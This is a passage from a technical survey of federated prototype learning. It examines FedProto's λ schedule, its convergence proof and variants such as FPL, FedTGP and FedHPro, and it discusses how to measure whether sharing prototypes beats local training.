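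Prototypes can also stay close together when λ is not obviously too large. Casado-Diez and colleagues measured how well FedProto's features clustered on CIFAR-10 using the silhouette score, which compares each sample's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class and runs from −1 to 1. FedProto's score stayed between −0.06 and −0.04 from round 10 to round 100, and its global prototypes remained clumped together. Yet its accuracy in their main comparison was about 89%. A client with three classes only has to separate those three, and it can apparently do so even when the overall arrangement is poor.

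### Increasing λ during training

FedProto uses the same λ in every round. Casado-Diez and colleagues argue that this is harmful early in training, when the extractors have learned little and the global prototypes are averages of nearly meaningless features. The distances to these prototypes are then large, and a squared loss pulls features toward them in proportion to distance. The consistency loss is therefore strongest when the prototypes are least informative, and it can outweigh the classification loss that would have improved the features.

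Their remedy is to omit the consistency loss for the first 20 rounds and then raise λ steadily from 0 to 0.7 by round 100. Accuracy was lower when the increase started in the first round or very late. The shape of the curve mattered little as long as it was smooth. *FedAPA* (Guo, Mao and Ho, 2025), which counts people in a room from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, also starts λ at 0. It raises λ along a cosine curve that is still below 0.1 at round 10 and reaches 1 after 50 rounds.

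The measured benefit of a gradual increase is small. On CIFAR-100 with about ten classes per client, it raised FedProto's accuracy with the decision head from 79.91% to 80.85%. FedProto's results had a standard deviation of 0.59 points over three runs. The gain was larger with nearest prototypes, where accuracy reached 82.52%. Casado-Diez and colleagues give two figures for FedProto in this setting, 79.70% and 80.98%, so the gain was either 2.8 or 1.5 points. Most of FedSAP's improvement came from its contrastive loss, which raised head accuracy to 87.45% without changing the schedule.

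It is also unclear whether immature features explain the gain. The problem should be worst when clients train from scratch, as they did on FEMNIST, but the full FedSAP system did no better than FedProto overall on that dataset. It was 0.8 points ahead with three classes per client, 0.1 behind with four and 0.5 behind with five. The clear gains were on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where clients began with a pretrained network. Some of the benefit could also come from a lower average λ, since increasing λ gradually reduced its average to 0.28 here. Comparing a schedule with a smaller constant λ before adopting it would help show whether the gradual increase itself matters.

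### What FedProto's convergence proof guarantees

Training could in principle go round in circles, since each client trains toward the prototypes and the prototypes then move because the clients have trained. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm this movement can do. They make four assumptions:

- The gradient of a client's loss changes smoothly. If the weights move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most $L_1$ times that distance.
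- Gradients computed on batches are correct on average, with variance at most $\sigma^2$.
- The average length of a batch gradient is at most $G$.
- If the extractor's weights move by some distance, each feature vector moves by at most $L_2$ times that distance.

Their first theorem follows one client through one round, from the moment it receives a set of global prototypes to the moment it receives the next. With $E$ local training steps and learning rate $\eta$, the expected loss satisfies

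$$\mathcal L_{\text{after}} \le \mathcal L_{\text{before}} - \text{progress} + \text{noise} + \text{jump}$$

with

$$\text{progress} = \eta\Big(1 - \frac{\eta L_1}{2}\Big)\sum_{e}\|\nabla \mathcal L_e\|^2, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{E L_1}{2}(\eta\sigma)^2, \qquad \text{jump} = \lambda\, \eta\, E\, G\, L_2$$

where the sum runs over the local steps. The progress from training is larger when the gradients are larger. The noise term is the cost of computing gradients on batches. The last term covers the jump in the loss when the server replaces the prototypes.

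The size of that jump depends on how far the global prototype moves. In $E$ steps, a client's weights move by at most $\eta E G$ on average, so its features and local prototypes move by at most $L_2 \eta E G$. The global prototype is an average of local ones, so it moves no further than that. By the triangle inequality, a client's distance to the global prototype grows by at most the distance the prototype moves. Multiplying this bound by λ gives the last term.

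The loss is therefore certain to fall in a round only if the progress outweighs the noise and the jump. Tan and colleagues derive a condition on λ for this:

$$\lambda < \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal L\|^2}{L_2\, E\, G}$$

where the gradient is the one at the start of the round. As training approaches a solution, this gradient shrinks toward zero and so does the largest permitted λ. Any fixed positive λ will eventually break the condition if the gradients become small enough. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it reduces the progress and the jump in the same proportion.

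The second theorem adds up the rounds. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the starting loss and the optimum. After $T$ rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

$$\frac{2}{2-\eta L_1}\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\eta\, T E} + \frac{\eta L_1}{2}\sigma^2 + \lambda\, G L_2\Big)$$

More rounds reduce the first term and a smaller learning rate reduces the effect of the second, but the third keeps the bound from falling below about $\lambda L_2 G$. The theorem therefore requires $\lambda < \varepsilon/(L_2 G)$ to bring the average below a target $\varepsilon$. If $L_2 = 1$ and $G = 10$, for example, a target of 0.01 requires λ below 0.001, and at λ = 1 the bound never falls below 10. These constants are hard to measure for a real network, and Tan and colleagues chose λ by grid search instead.

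For a fixed λ, the theorem therefore guarantees only that a client gets near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all. It is a stationary point of the client's own training loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data or agreement between the clients' features. The guarantee is strongest at λ = 0, where the floor disappears and the clients share nothing, so it doesn't justify sharing prototypes.

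The proof also has a gap. It defines the consistency loss with squared distances but bounds the jump using plain distances. For squared distances, the jump also depends on how far the features are from the prototypes. Assuming that no feature vector is longer than $R$ would fix this. The jump would then be at most $4R$ times the proof's bound, and the condition would become $\lambda < \varepsilon/(4R L_2 G)$. Using plain distances throughout would not work as easily, because their gradient changes abruptly where the distance is zero, which violates the smoothness assumption.

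In their analysis of a contrastive variant, Guo and colleagues assume bounded features from the start and explicitly report the same kind of floor, proportional to λ. Their single-round bound also includes a penalty for changing λ between rounds. Both analyses support using a small λ late in training, when gradients are small. However, the schedules that Guo and colleagues and Casado-Diez and colleagues use in practice end with λ at its highest value.

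## Choosing a richer summary than one average per class

FedProto's single average per class works if the class forms one cluster. If it doesn't, the average can lie where the class has no examples.

Suppose eight clients each hold images of the digits 7 and 1. Four have plain 7s, with the local prototype (1, 1), and four have 7s with a crossbar, with the local prototype (7, 1). The prototype for 1 is (3, 3) on all eight. Averaging the local prototypes for 7 gives a global prototype of (4, 1), which is 3 away from both styles of 7 but only 2.24 from the prototype for 1. Plain 7s start 2.83 away from the 1s, and the consistency loss pulls them toward the global prototype, which is closer to the 1s.

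The average also depends on which clients contribute. If six clients have plain 7s and two have crossed ones, the unweighted mean moves to (2.5, 1), which is 1.5 from the plain 7s and 4.5 from the crossed ones. The crossed 7s are now slightly closer to the prototype for 1 (4.47) than to the prototype for 7. Weighting by sample count corrects this only if the minority has more data.

Both cases include the prototype failure that Yan and colleagues describe. In their illustration, the global prototype is at a distance of about 104 from the local prototype of the same class but only 81 from that of another class. They address this with the pooling step that shortens FedRFQ's vectors, but each class still has only one vector, which cannot represent two styles.

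Domain shift is the term for differences in what a class looks like. Researchers often study it using Digits, the four collections of digit images mentioned earlier, and Office Caltech, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources. Most of the systems below also share model weights, so their accuracy figures don't show what prototypes achieve alone.

### Pushing features away from other classes

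The simplest change keeps the average and alters how clients use it. Mu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *FedProc*, replaced the distance to the global prototype with a contrastive loss, which pulls a feature toward its own class's prototype and pushes it away from the others. For a sample of class $y$ with feature vector $h$, the general form is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\bar P_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(h,\bar P_c)/\tau}}$$

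This is cross-entropy with the prototypes in place of the decision head's weight vectors. It pushes a feature away from the prototypes of other classes, and most strongly from the ones most similar to it. The sum includes classes that the client doesn't hold, so a client with only the digits 2, 3 and 4 also learns to keep its features away from the 5s. A poisoned prototype for 5 can therefore affect that client too.

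The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar classes. Suppose a feature has cosine similarity 0.9 with its own prototype and 0.6 with the only other prototype. At $\tau = 1$, its own class gets 57% of the total, so training still has a large loss to reduce. At $\tau = 0.07$, its own class gets about 99%, and little loss remains. FedProc's formula has no temperature, which is the same as $\tau = 1$. With ten classes spread as evenly as possible and every feature exactly on its prototype, its loss would still be 1.38.

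In round $t$ of $T$, FedProc weights the contrastive loss by $1 - t/T$ and the classification loss by $t/T$. Training thus begins with the prototypes alone and ends with almost only the labels, the reverse of the schedule that Casado-Diez and colleagues recommend. This can work partly because collapsing all classes into one point minimises a plain distance but not a contrastive loss, although the first prototypes still come from an untrained network.

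FedProc's server only has to compute averages, but clients send model weights as well as prototypes. When Mu and colleagues tested it under label skew on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, it reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for the best existing method. Most of the competing figures came from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

FedProc did worse than FedAvg under domain shift. *Rethinking Federated Learning with Domain Shift* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies of 77.89% for FedProc and 80.14% for FedAvg on Digits, and 51.17% and 54.36% on Office Caltech. The contrastive idea itself is probably not the cause, because the paper's own contrastive loss, used with ordinary averages, $\tau = 0.02$ and no fading schedule, reached 80.82% on Digits and 56.37% on Office Caltech.

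In FedPCL (2022), each client builds its features from a set of pretrained models and contrasts them with other clients' individual prototypes as well as with averages. The server therefore has to send out the local prototypes. With 20 clients holding four classes each, every client would download 80 vectors instead of ten averages. *Taming Cross-Domain Representation Variance in Federated Prototype Learning with Heterogeneous Data Domains* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the extra communication and the loss of privacy. In its domain-shift tests on five digit datasets, FedPCL reached 65.59% and FedProto 62.95%.

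Adding a contrastive loss does not always help. *FedCPD* (2025) found that, with FedAvg as the base system, pulling features toward the prototypes worked better alone than with a contrastive loss. With FedRep, in which clients share the extractor but keep their own heads, the combination worked best.

### Several prototypes per class

In the example with two styles of 7, the obvious remedy is to keep two prototypes. Huang and colleagues do this on the server in FPL. Clients still send one prototype per class, along with their model weights. For each class, the server links every local prototype to its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, and all connected prototypes form one cluster. This algorithm, called FINCH, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The server then sends back the mean of each cluster.

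It also sends the unweighted mean of the cluster means, which Huang and colleagues call the unbiased prototype. With six plain and two crossed clients, the clusters are at (1, 1) and (7, 1), and the unbiased prototype is (4, 1) instead of (2.5, 1). The six plain clients no longer outweigh the two crossed ones, but the point is again 3 away from both styles.

Clients use the cluster prototypes in a contrastive loss and add the squared distance to the unbiased prototype. Write $\mathcal P_y$ for the cluster prototypes of class $y$ and $\mathcal P$ for those of all classes:

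$$\mathcal L_{\text{cluster}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{P \in \mathcal P_y} e^{\cos(h,P)/\tau}}{\sum_{P \in \mathcal P} e^{\cos(h,P)/\tau}}$$

At FPL's temperature of 0.02, a cluster whose similarity to a feature is 0.1 higher than another's has a term 148 times as large, so each feature is pulled almost entirely toward the nearest cluster of its own class. Crossed 7s can then stay where they are. The squared distance counteracts this by pulling both styles toward the midpoint. *An Enhanced Federated Prototype Learning Method under Domain Shift* (2024) argues that pulling features toward every prototype of their class can harm generalisation, because some differences between domains are real.

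FPL reached 83.12% accuracy on Digits and 61.63% on Office Caltech, compared with 81.16% and 58.47% for a version of FedProto that also shared weights. Replacing global averages with cluster prototypes in the contrastive loss added only 0.62 points on Digits and 2.08 on Office Caltech.

FINCH links every prototype to a neighbour, so every cluster has at least two members. A client whose data looks unlike everyone else's therefore cannot get a cluster of its own. In the Office Caltech tests, only one client held images from the Webcam source. With the cluster loss alone, accuracy on Webcam fell from 45.86% to 43.62%, while it rose on the other three sources.

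Clustering on the server also can't separate the two styles if one client holds both, because that client has already averaged them. In FedPLVM, the system of Wang, Bian and colleagues, each client runs FINCH on the feature vectors of each class and sends the cluster means. The server clusters these means again and returns the result. The contrastive loss raises cosine similarities to the power 0.25 before comparing them. A small change in similarity then has about three times as much effect at 0.2 as at 0.9, so the loss keeps pushing other classes away even when they are already fairly distinct. A correction term pulls features toward all the prototypes of their own class.

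The test used five clients, each holding 100 training images from a different digit collection. Accuracy was 63.54% when the clients and server both used averages, 66.40% when only the server used clustering, and 69.48% when both used clustering. On house numbers, the hardest collection, accuracy rose from 33.10% to 43.70%. Clustering a second time on the server made no clear difference to accuracy, but it cut the number of prototypes each client downloaded from about 101 to 21.

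The 101 prototypes come from five clients with ten classes each, or about two per class from each client. Each client had about ten images per class, so a typical prototype was the average of about five. Compared with one average per class, this doubles the upload and hides individual images less well.

### Prototypes trained on the server

The server can also treat the local prototypes as training data and learn the global ones. In FedTGP, Zhang and colleagues do this to keep the classes apart. As implemented in OpenFGL, the server stores one learned vector per class and passes it through a small two-layer network to produce the global prototype $\hat P_c$. For each local prototype $P_{k,c}$, it minimises

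$$-\log \frac{e^{-(d(P_{k,c},\hat P_c)+\delta)}}{e^{-(d(P_{k,c},\hat P_c)+\delta)} + \sum_{c' \neq c} e^{-d(P_{k,c},\hat P_{c'})}}$$

where $d$ is Euclidean distance. The margin $\delta$ makes a local prototype's distance to its own class count as longer than it is. The loss is therefore small only when the own-class prototype is closer than every other by more than $\delta$. The server sets $\delta$ to the largest distance between the average prototypes of any two classes, up to a fixed cap. In the example, training would probably move the prototype for 7 away from the 1s and the prototype for 1 away from the 7s. Each class still has only one prototype, so the two styles of 7 still share a target.

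FedTGP sends the same data as FedProto and works when clients have different networks. With twelve different architectures, it beat the other methods by up to 9.08 percentage points. However, *Dual-Distilled Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Adaptive Margins for Trainable Global Prototypes* (2025) found that FedTGP's margins also shrink after a few rounds. A large margin is not always desirable either. A cat resembles a dog more than a truck, and pushing all three equally far apart discards that similarity, which could help with new images.

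Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Federated Prototype Learning*, stop using local prototypes altogether. In their system, FedLSA, clients send only model weights. The server averages these and trains one vector per class, called an anchor, so that the averaged decision head assigns it to the right class. A second loss pushes the anchors apart:

$$\log \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{a_i \cdot a_j/\tau}$$

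where $a_i$ is the anchor of class $i$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The server runs 500 passes of this training per round. Clients scale their features to length one and use the anchors in a contrastive loss. The anchors avoid the quirks of any one client's average, but they rely on the averaged head, which label skew can distort. Fu and colleagues tested only domain shift.

FedLSA raised average accuracy on Office Caltech from FedAvg's 53.20% to 60.22%, but the gain comes from very few images. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 58 images for Webcam and 30 for DSLR, where FedLSA got ten and four more right than FedAvg. It got five fewer right on the two larger sources combined. Because the average counts all four sources equally, it shows a larger gain than the full set of 502 test images, on which accuracy rose from about 58% to 60%. On Digits, a much larger collection,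 FedLSA gained 2.67 points. In the same study, FedProto did worse than FedAvg on Office Caltech, and FPL gained only 0.12 points on PACS, a collection of photographs and art, so results for these methods vary a lot between set-ups.

FedHPro, by Wang and colleagues, fits prototypes to gradients. Each client averages, over its samples of a class, the gradient of the classification loss at the feature vector, and sends this in place of the local prototype:

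$$g_{k,c} = \frac{1}{n_{k,c}} \sum_{x \in D_{k,c}} \nabla_h \mathcal L_{\text{class}}$$

For each class $c$, the server takes the plain mean gradient $g_c$ over the clients that hold that class. It also keeps five learned vectors per class, called hyper-prototypes, runs them through the averaged head and computes their mean gradient $\hat g_c$. It then adjusts the vectors for 30 steps to minimise $1 - \cos(g_c, \hat g_c)$. Clients use the five vectors in a contrastive loss and the mean of those vectors in a distance loss.

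With a single-layer head, the gradient is a mix of the head's weight vectors. For ten classes, it can vary in at most nine independent directions, however long the feature vector is. Within a round, matching the gradient can therefore move a 512-number hyper-prototype only in those directions, and its components in all other directions keep their starting values. Hyper-prototypes can capture how the head confuses the classes, but not everything an average of features contains.

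They nevertheless performed best in tests by Wang and colleagues that covered label skew, domain shift and a long-tailed dataset, in which the rarest class had 50 images and the commonest 5,000. All methods in the table shared model weights:

| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, six of seven clients with one class | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Office Caltech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FedAvg | 80.59% | 74.48% | 60.79% | 55.42% |
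| FedProto | 81.61% | 75.32% | 60.37% | 58.26% |
| FedTGP | 84.14% | 77.95% | 61.94% | 59.39% |
| FedHPro | 85.98% | 79.70% | 64.75% | 64.52% |

Only part of this gain comes from the gradient matching. On Digits, FedHPro reached 84.80% accuracy, compared with 81.35% when ordinary averages replaced the hyper-prototypes in its losses and 78.82% for FedAvg. The losses therefore account for about 2.5 points of the gain over FedAvg, and the hyper-prototypes for about 3.5. Traffic for 20 clients was 388 megabytes per round, compared with 380 for FedAvg. A round of training took 35 seconds, compared with 23 for FedAvg and 45 for FedTGP.

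### Weighting by distance from the centre

Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FedPKDA*, return to one average per class but change the weights. Clients limit the range of their features, compute local prototypes and add random noise for privacy. The server finds the centre $\mu$ of a class's prototypes and measures each one's Mahalanobis distance from it, which counts a deviation as smaller in directions where the prototypes vary more:

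$$d_k = \sqrt{(P_k-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (P_k-\mu)}, \qquad a_k = \frac{1/d_k}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the prototypes, plus a tiny constant so that it can be inverted. The formula is meant to give outliers less weight.

This weighting will usually have almost no effect. If $n$ clients hold a class and $n$ is no larger than the number of values in a prototype, every client is at essentially the same distance, $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, from the centre. This is because an outlier stretches the covariance in its own direction by just enough to cancel its extra distance. For the earlier local prototypes (2, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 4), all three distances are 1.15, so the result is the plain mean. Replacing (4, 4) with (400, 400) leaves the weights unchanged. FedPKDA's main tests had 20 clients, of which 4 to 12 took part in each round, probably far fewer than the number of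 values in a prototype.

The system was still accurate, reaching 44.91% on CIFAR-100 with label skew (α = 0.3) and four clients per round, compared with 40.68% for the best competitor and 20.66% for FedProto. Its clients also share their extractors' weights and align features with both their own prototypes and the global ones, shifting gradually toward the global ones. A base version without these prototype components already reached 41.55%. The results support the system as a whole but give no reason to use the distance weights.

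### Which summary to use

The table lists what each system requires and the kinds of heterogeneity covered by the tests above.

| System | Clients send | Server computes | Tested under |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProc | Prototypes and model weights | Averages | Label skew, domain shift |
| FedPCL | Prototypes, which the server passes on | Averages | Domain shift |
| FPL | Prototypes and model weights | Clusters and their means | Domain shift |
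| FedPLVM | About twice as many prototypes, and model weights | Clusters of clusters | Domain shift |
| FedTGP | Prototypes only | Training of a small network | Label skew, different architectures |
| FedLSA | Model weights only | Training of anchors, 500 passes | Domain shift |
| FedHPro | One gradient per class, and model weights | 30 fitting steps per round | Label skew, long-tailed classes, domain shift |
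| FedPKDA | Noisy prototypes and extractor weights | Covariance and weighted average | Label skew |

A developer should first check whether the plain average is failing. The server can use data it already has to count the local prototypes that are closer to another class's global prototype than to their own class's. If there are few, a more complicated summary will probably help little. This check can miss a client whose examples of one class come in two styles, so clients should also cluster their own features and compare accuracy between the clusters.

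FedTGP is the best-supported choice when clients have different architectures or lack the bandwidth to send model weights. It is also a good first choice under label skew, where the main problem is usually that classes lie too close together. FedHPro was more accurate, but it requires all clients to use the same architecture and loses nearly all the savings in communication.

Cluster prototypes directly address domain shift. Clustering on the server is enough if each client has one style and several clients share it. If styles vary within clients, clustering on the client should help more, as long as each cluster contains enough samples to protect individual images. Clustering doesn't require shared weights, but the tests of FPL and FedPLVM used them, so a system without them needs its own test.

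It is best to change the summary and the loss separately. In the experiments that did this, a better summary usually added 0.5 to 6 points of accuracy, and the new loss often accounted for much of the total gain. Trained prototypes make auditing harder. An auditor can recompute an average from the clients' submissions, but can reproduce FedTGP's prototypes or FedLSA's anchors only if the server also keeps the starting values, random seeds and training settings from every round.

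## Measuring whether sharing prototypes helps

Most comparisons so far have been between federated methods. A developer also needs to know whether clients do better by sharing prototypes than by training alone, since training alone requires no communication and keeps out other clients' poisoned prototypes.

### Training alone as the baseline

The simplest way to get this baseline is to run the same program with λ = 0. Each client should keep the same training and test images, starting weights and number of passes over its data. A FedProto client that trains for 100 rounds with one pass per round makes 100 passes, so stopping the baseline after 20 could make sharing look better than it is. The developer should tune the learning rate for both versions, and λ for FedProto, on data kept separate from the test images.

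How the data is split among clients can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. In CIFAR-10 tests by Tan and colleagues, clients held an average of three classes each. Clients training alone reached 79.72% accuracy when the standard deviation of the number of classes per client was 1, but 68.15% when it was 2. The 11.6-point difference is more than twice what FedProto gained over local training on the first split. A comparison between FedProto and local training is therefore meaningful only if both use the same split, and a result from one split may not hold on another.

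An average can also hide clients that lose by taking part. Suppose five clients get these results:

| Client | Alone | With prototypes | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 89% | −1 |
| B | 85% | 86% | +1 |
| C | 80% | 81% | +1 |
| D | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| E | 45% | 64% | +19 |
| Mean | 72% | 78% | +6 |

Nearly all of the gain goes to D and E, and A would have done better alone. The mean gain of 6 points has a standard error of 3.8 points, so five clients are too few to establish it. Comparing each client with itself is still better than comparing the two means, because it removes differences in task difficulty between clients. A report should give the mean and spread of the changes, and the number of clients that got worse.

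### FedProto's original results

Tan and colleagues used 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Each held three, four or five classes on average, with about 100 training samples per class, and made one pass over its data per round. The clients trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and FEMNIST, and a pretrained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

The competing methods all share weights in some form. FedProx is FedAvg with a penalty that keeps each client's weights near the global ones. FedPer and FedRep share the feature extractor but leave each client its own decision head. FeSEM sorts clients into groups and trains one model per group. The table gives average test accuracy, with the best of these four methods in the "best other" column:

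| Dataset | Classes per client | Alone | FedAvg | Best other | FedProto | FedProto, differing networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 3 | 94.05% | 95.04% | 96.26% (FedProx) | 97.13% | 97.07% |
| MNIST | 4 | 93.35% | 94.32% | 97.06% (FeSEM) | 96.80% | 96.65% |
| MNIST | 5 | 92.92% | 93.22% | 96.31% (FeSEM) | 96.70% | 96.22% |
| FEMNIST | 3 | 92.50% | 94.50% | 94.53% (FedProx) | 96.82% | 97.10% |
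| FEMNIST | 4 | 91.16% | 91.39% | 91.41% (FedRep) | 94.93% | 94.83% |
| FEMNIST | 5 | 87.91% | 90.95% | 91.33% (FedProx) | 93.67% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 79.72% | 81.72% | 84.38% (FedPer) | 84.49% | 83.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 67.62% | 76.77% | 79.20% (FedProx) | 79.12% | 79.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 58.64% | 75.74% | 76.21% (FedPer) | 77.08% | 76.94% |

FedProto beat local training in all nine settings. The gain was 3 to 6 points on the two handwriting datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it grew from 4.8 points with three classes to 18.4 with five. But Tan and colleagues list local training with zero communication rounds and don't report how many passes those clients made over their data, so part of the gain could come from unequal amounts of training.

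FedProto's lead over the methods that share weights was much smaller, except on FEMNIST. With three CIFAR-10 classes per client, it was only 0.11 points ahead of FedPer. When the number of classes varied more between clients, FedPer was ahead, 84.51% to 81.75% with three classes and 72.43% to 71.17% with five. These results support using FedProto to get similar accuracy with far less communication, more than to get higher accuracy.

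The main table gives 95.04% for FedAvg on MNIST with three classes, but the appendix gives 91.40% for the same setting, so FedProto's lead there was either 2.1 or 5.7 points.

Tan and colleagues also report that accuracy varied much less between clients with FedProto. On CIFAR-10 with three classes, the spread was 1.97 points, compared with 9.45 for local training. This would be an advantage because fewer clients would have very poor models. The MNIST figure of 0.30 points is harder to believe. MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, so a client with three digits can test on about 3,000. At 97% accuracy, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.3 points between equally good clients. Differences in how many digits clients have and how hard those digits are should widen the spread further, so this figure may measure something else, such as variation between repeated runs.

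The last column of the table shows that giving clients different networks lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but the networks were nearly the same. On MNIST and FEMNIST they differed by a few channels per convolutional layer, and on CIFAR-10 only in stride, the step by which a convolutional filter moves across the image. The result is weak evidence about a system in which one client runs a 10-layer network and another a 150-layer one.

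### Accuracy on a client's own classes

The percentages in the table are averages over clients, each tested on its own few classes. With three equally common classes, guessing gives 33%, and with ten it gives 10%. An accuracy of 84% on three classes is therefore a weaker result than 84% on ten. One way to adjust for this is to calculate how far a model gets from guessing to perfection:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

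where $n$ is the number of classes. If every CIFAR-10 client had exactly the average number of classes, FedProto would score 77% on this measure with three classes and 71% with five. Local training would score 70% and 48%.

The same effect makes personal models look better as label skew increases. In *From Coordinate Matching to Structural Alignment*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured FedProto's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 54.34% at α = 1, 61.53% at α = 0.5 and 85.81% at α = 0.1, the most skewed of the three. FedAvg's accuracy fell as skew increased in the tests of Lee and colleagues described earlier, because a global model has to distinguish all ten classes however they are divided. Neither trend shows that one method handles skew better than the other.

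When a client has more images of some classes than others, even 1/n is too low a baseline. If 70% of a client's images belong to one class, always predicting that class gives 70% accuracy. It helps to report this figure too, or to average accuracy over classes so that each counts equally.

Personal models can fail completely on classes missing from their client's data. Suppose a FedProto client with three CIFAR-10 classes gets 84.49% of its own test images right and never predicts the other seven classes. On a test set with equal numbers of images from all ten classes, it would score 0.3 × 84.49%, or about 25%.

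Testing FedAvg on each client's few classes has the opposite problem. The global model can predict any of the ten classes, including seven that never occur in that client's test, while a model trained on the client's three classes predicts only those. A fairer comparison would limit the global model to the client's classes or let the client fine-tune it before the test. If clients may later encounter new classes, the developer should also report accuracy on all classes.

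### Decision head or nearest prototype

Accuracy also depends on how a client turns features into predictions. Tan and colleagues define the prediction as the class whose prototype is closest to the input's features in Euclidean distance, but they also train a decision head and don't say which method produced the results in their tables.

The two rules can give different predictions for the same image. Suppose the head's weight vectors are (1, 0) for the digit 4 and (0, 1) for 5, and the prototypes are (4, 0) for 4 and (0, 1) for 5. The head gives an image with the feature vector (2, 1) scores of 2 and 1, so it predicts a 4. The image's distances to the prototypes are 2.24 and 2, so the nearest-prototype rule predicts a 5.

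"Nearest prototype" is itself ambiguous:

- With its own local prototypes, a client can predict only the classes it holds, and other clients affect the result only through training.
- With the global prototypes of its own classes, the candidate answers are the same, but the quality of the server's average affects each prediction directly.
- With all global prototypes, the client can also predict classes it has never seen. It has more ways to be wrong on its own test, and its extractor has had no training on the extra classes.

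The baseline should use the same classification rule as the method being tested. If a developer tests FedProto with nearest prototypes and local training with a head, any difference in results might come from the rule. Clients that train alone can use either rule, since they can compute local prototypes too. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Casado-Diez and colleagues, FedSAP beat FedProto with the head but lost to it with nearest prototypes.

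### Larger datasets and different architectures

FedProto still does well on easy image tasks. Rahman and colleagues compared seven personalised methods on handwritten digits, hand signs and a mix of five digit collections, and FedProto ranked in the top three. All seven methods are federated, so the ranking doesn't show whether any of them beat local training.

Wu and colleagues provide a harder test and a usable baseline. They ran FedProto and nine other methods in HtFLlib, an open-source library for federated learning with different architectures. In the main tests, 20 clients used nine versions of ResNet with between 4 and 152 layers. They trained for 300 rounds with five passes per round. The baseline has no prototype loss, which amounts to each client training alone. These are the results at α = 0.1:

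| Method | What clients share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No prototype loss | Nothing that affects training | 84.87% | 40.55% |
| LG-FedAvg | Decision heads | 84.53% | 42.56% |
| FedDistill | Average logits per class | 85.93% | 42.47% |
| FedProto | Prototypes | 85.81% | 41.07% |
| FedTGP | Prototypes | 85.73% | 41.37% |
| FedSAF | Prototypes | 88.03% | 44.06% |

FedProto gained 0.9 points over training alone on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. The reported variation was below 0.2 points, so the gains are probably real, but they are far smaller than those in the original experiment. One likely reason is that clients had more data. Dividing CIFAR-10's 60,000 images among 20 clients gives each 3,000, compared with about 300 training images per client in the three-class tests of Tan and colleagues. A client that can learn more from its own images needs less from others. A developer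 can check this explanation by repeating the comparison with a quarter or a tenth of each client's data.

FedSAF is Wu and colleagues' new system, so they had a reason to tune it carefully. It uses two prototype losses, one for class means and one for individual samples. Ordinary distance matching with the same two losses reached 86.40% on CIFAR-10, so about 0.6 points of FedSAF's 2.2-point lead over FedProto come from having two losses, and the remaining 1.6 from the way it compares features. All these figures are the best test accuracy over all rounds, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates. In practice, nobody can use the test set to pick the best round.

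FedProto fell behind as the architectures became more varied. With two or four architectures, it matched or beat FedDistill on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With nine, FedDistill beat it at every level of skew on both CIFAR datasets, even though FedDistill sends only about a fifth as much data on CIFAR-100. FedDistill shares logit vectors, whose positions mean the same thing at every client, unlike those in the feature vectors that FedProto shares.

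FedTGP's results weaken the case for using it by default when clients use different architectures. It beat FedProto by 0.6 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 with two and four architectures and on CIFAR-100 with two. In the other settings, the two were about equal or FedProto was ahead.

Some clients did worse with prototypes than without. When Wu and colleagues varied the weights of the two prototype losses on CIFAR-100, ordinary distance matching helped only if both weights were small. At large weights it reduced accuracy by up to 4.58 points, to about 36%. Clients with ResNets of up to 10 layers gained from every form of matching. From 18 layers upward, matching features directly to the prototypes helped little, and some clients ended up below the baseline. An organisation with a large model may therefore have no reason to join unless it gets something else in return.

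Wu and colleagues also tested text classification, domain shift and systems with up to 200 clients. Those comparisons include no local baseline, so they show which prototype loss works better but not whether sharing prototypes helps.

### Why matching positions can hurt

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to different networks having different feature spaces. They collected all clients' prototypes and measured how many independent directions were needed to describe them. Prototypes from clients with different architectures needed far more directions than prototypes from clients with the same architecture, even when the same-architecture clients had trained separately.

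They also split the consistency loss into two parts. Let the rows of $Z$ be a client's feature vectors and the rows of $P$ the matching global prototypes, all scaled to length one. Let $R$ be any rotation or reflection of the feature space, and $R^*$ the one that brings $P$ closest to $Z$. Then

$$\|Z-P\|^2 = \|Z-PR^*\|^2 + 2\big(\langle Z, PR^*\rangle - \langle Z,P\rangle\big)$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The first part measures whether the classes have the same arrangement relative to one another. The second is the extra cost of having that arrangement in a different orientation.

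Suppose a client's features for the digits 4 and 5 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the global prototypes are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The total loss is 4. Swapping the two coordinates of the client's features makes them match the prototypes, so the first part of the loss is 0 and all of it comes from the second. The client already separates the digits perfectly, but the consistency loss still pushes it to rearrange its features. A small λ weakens this pressure, which fits the finding that only weak matching helped.

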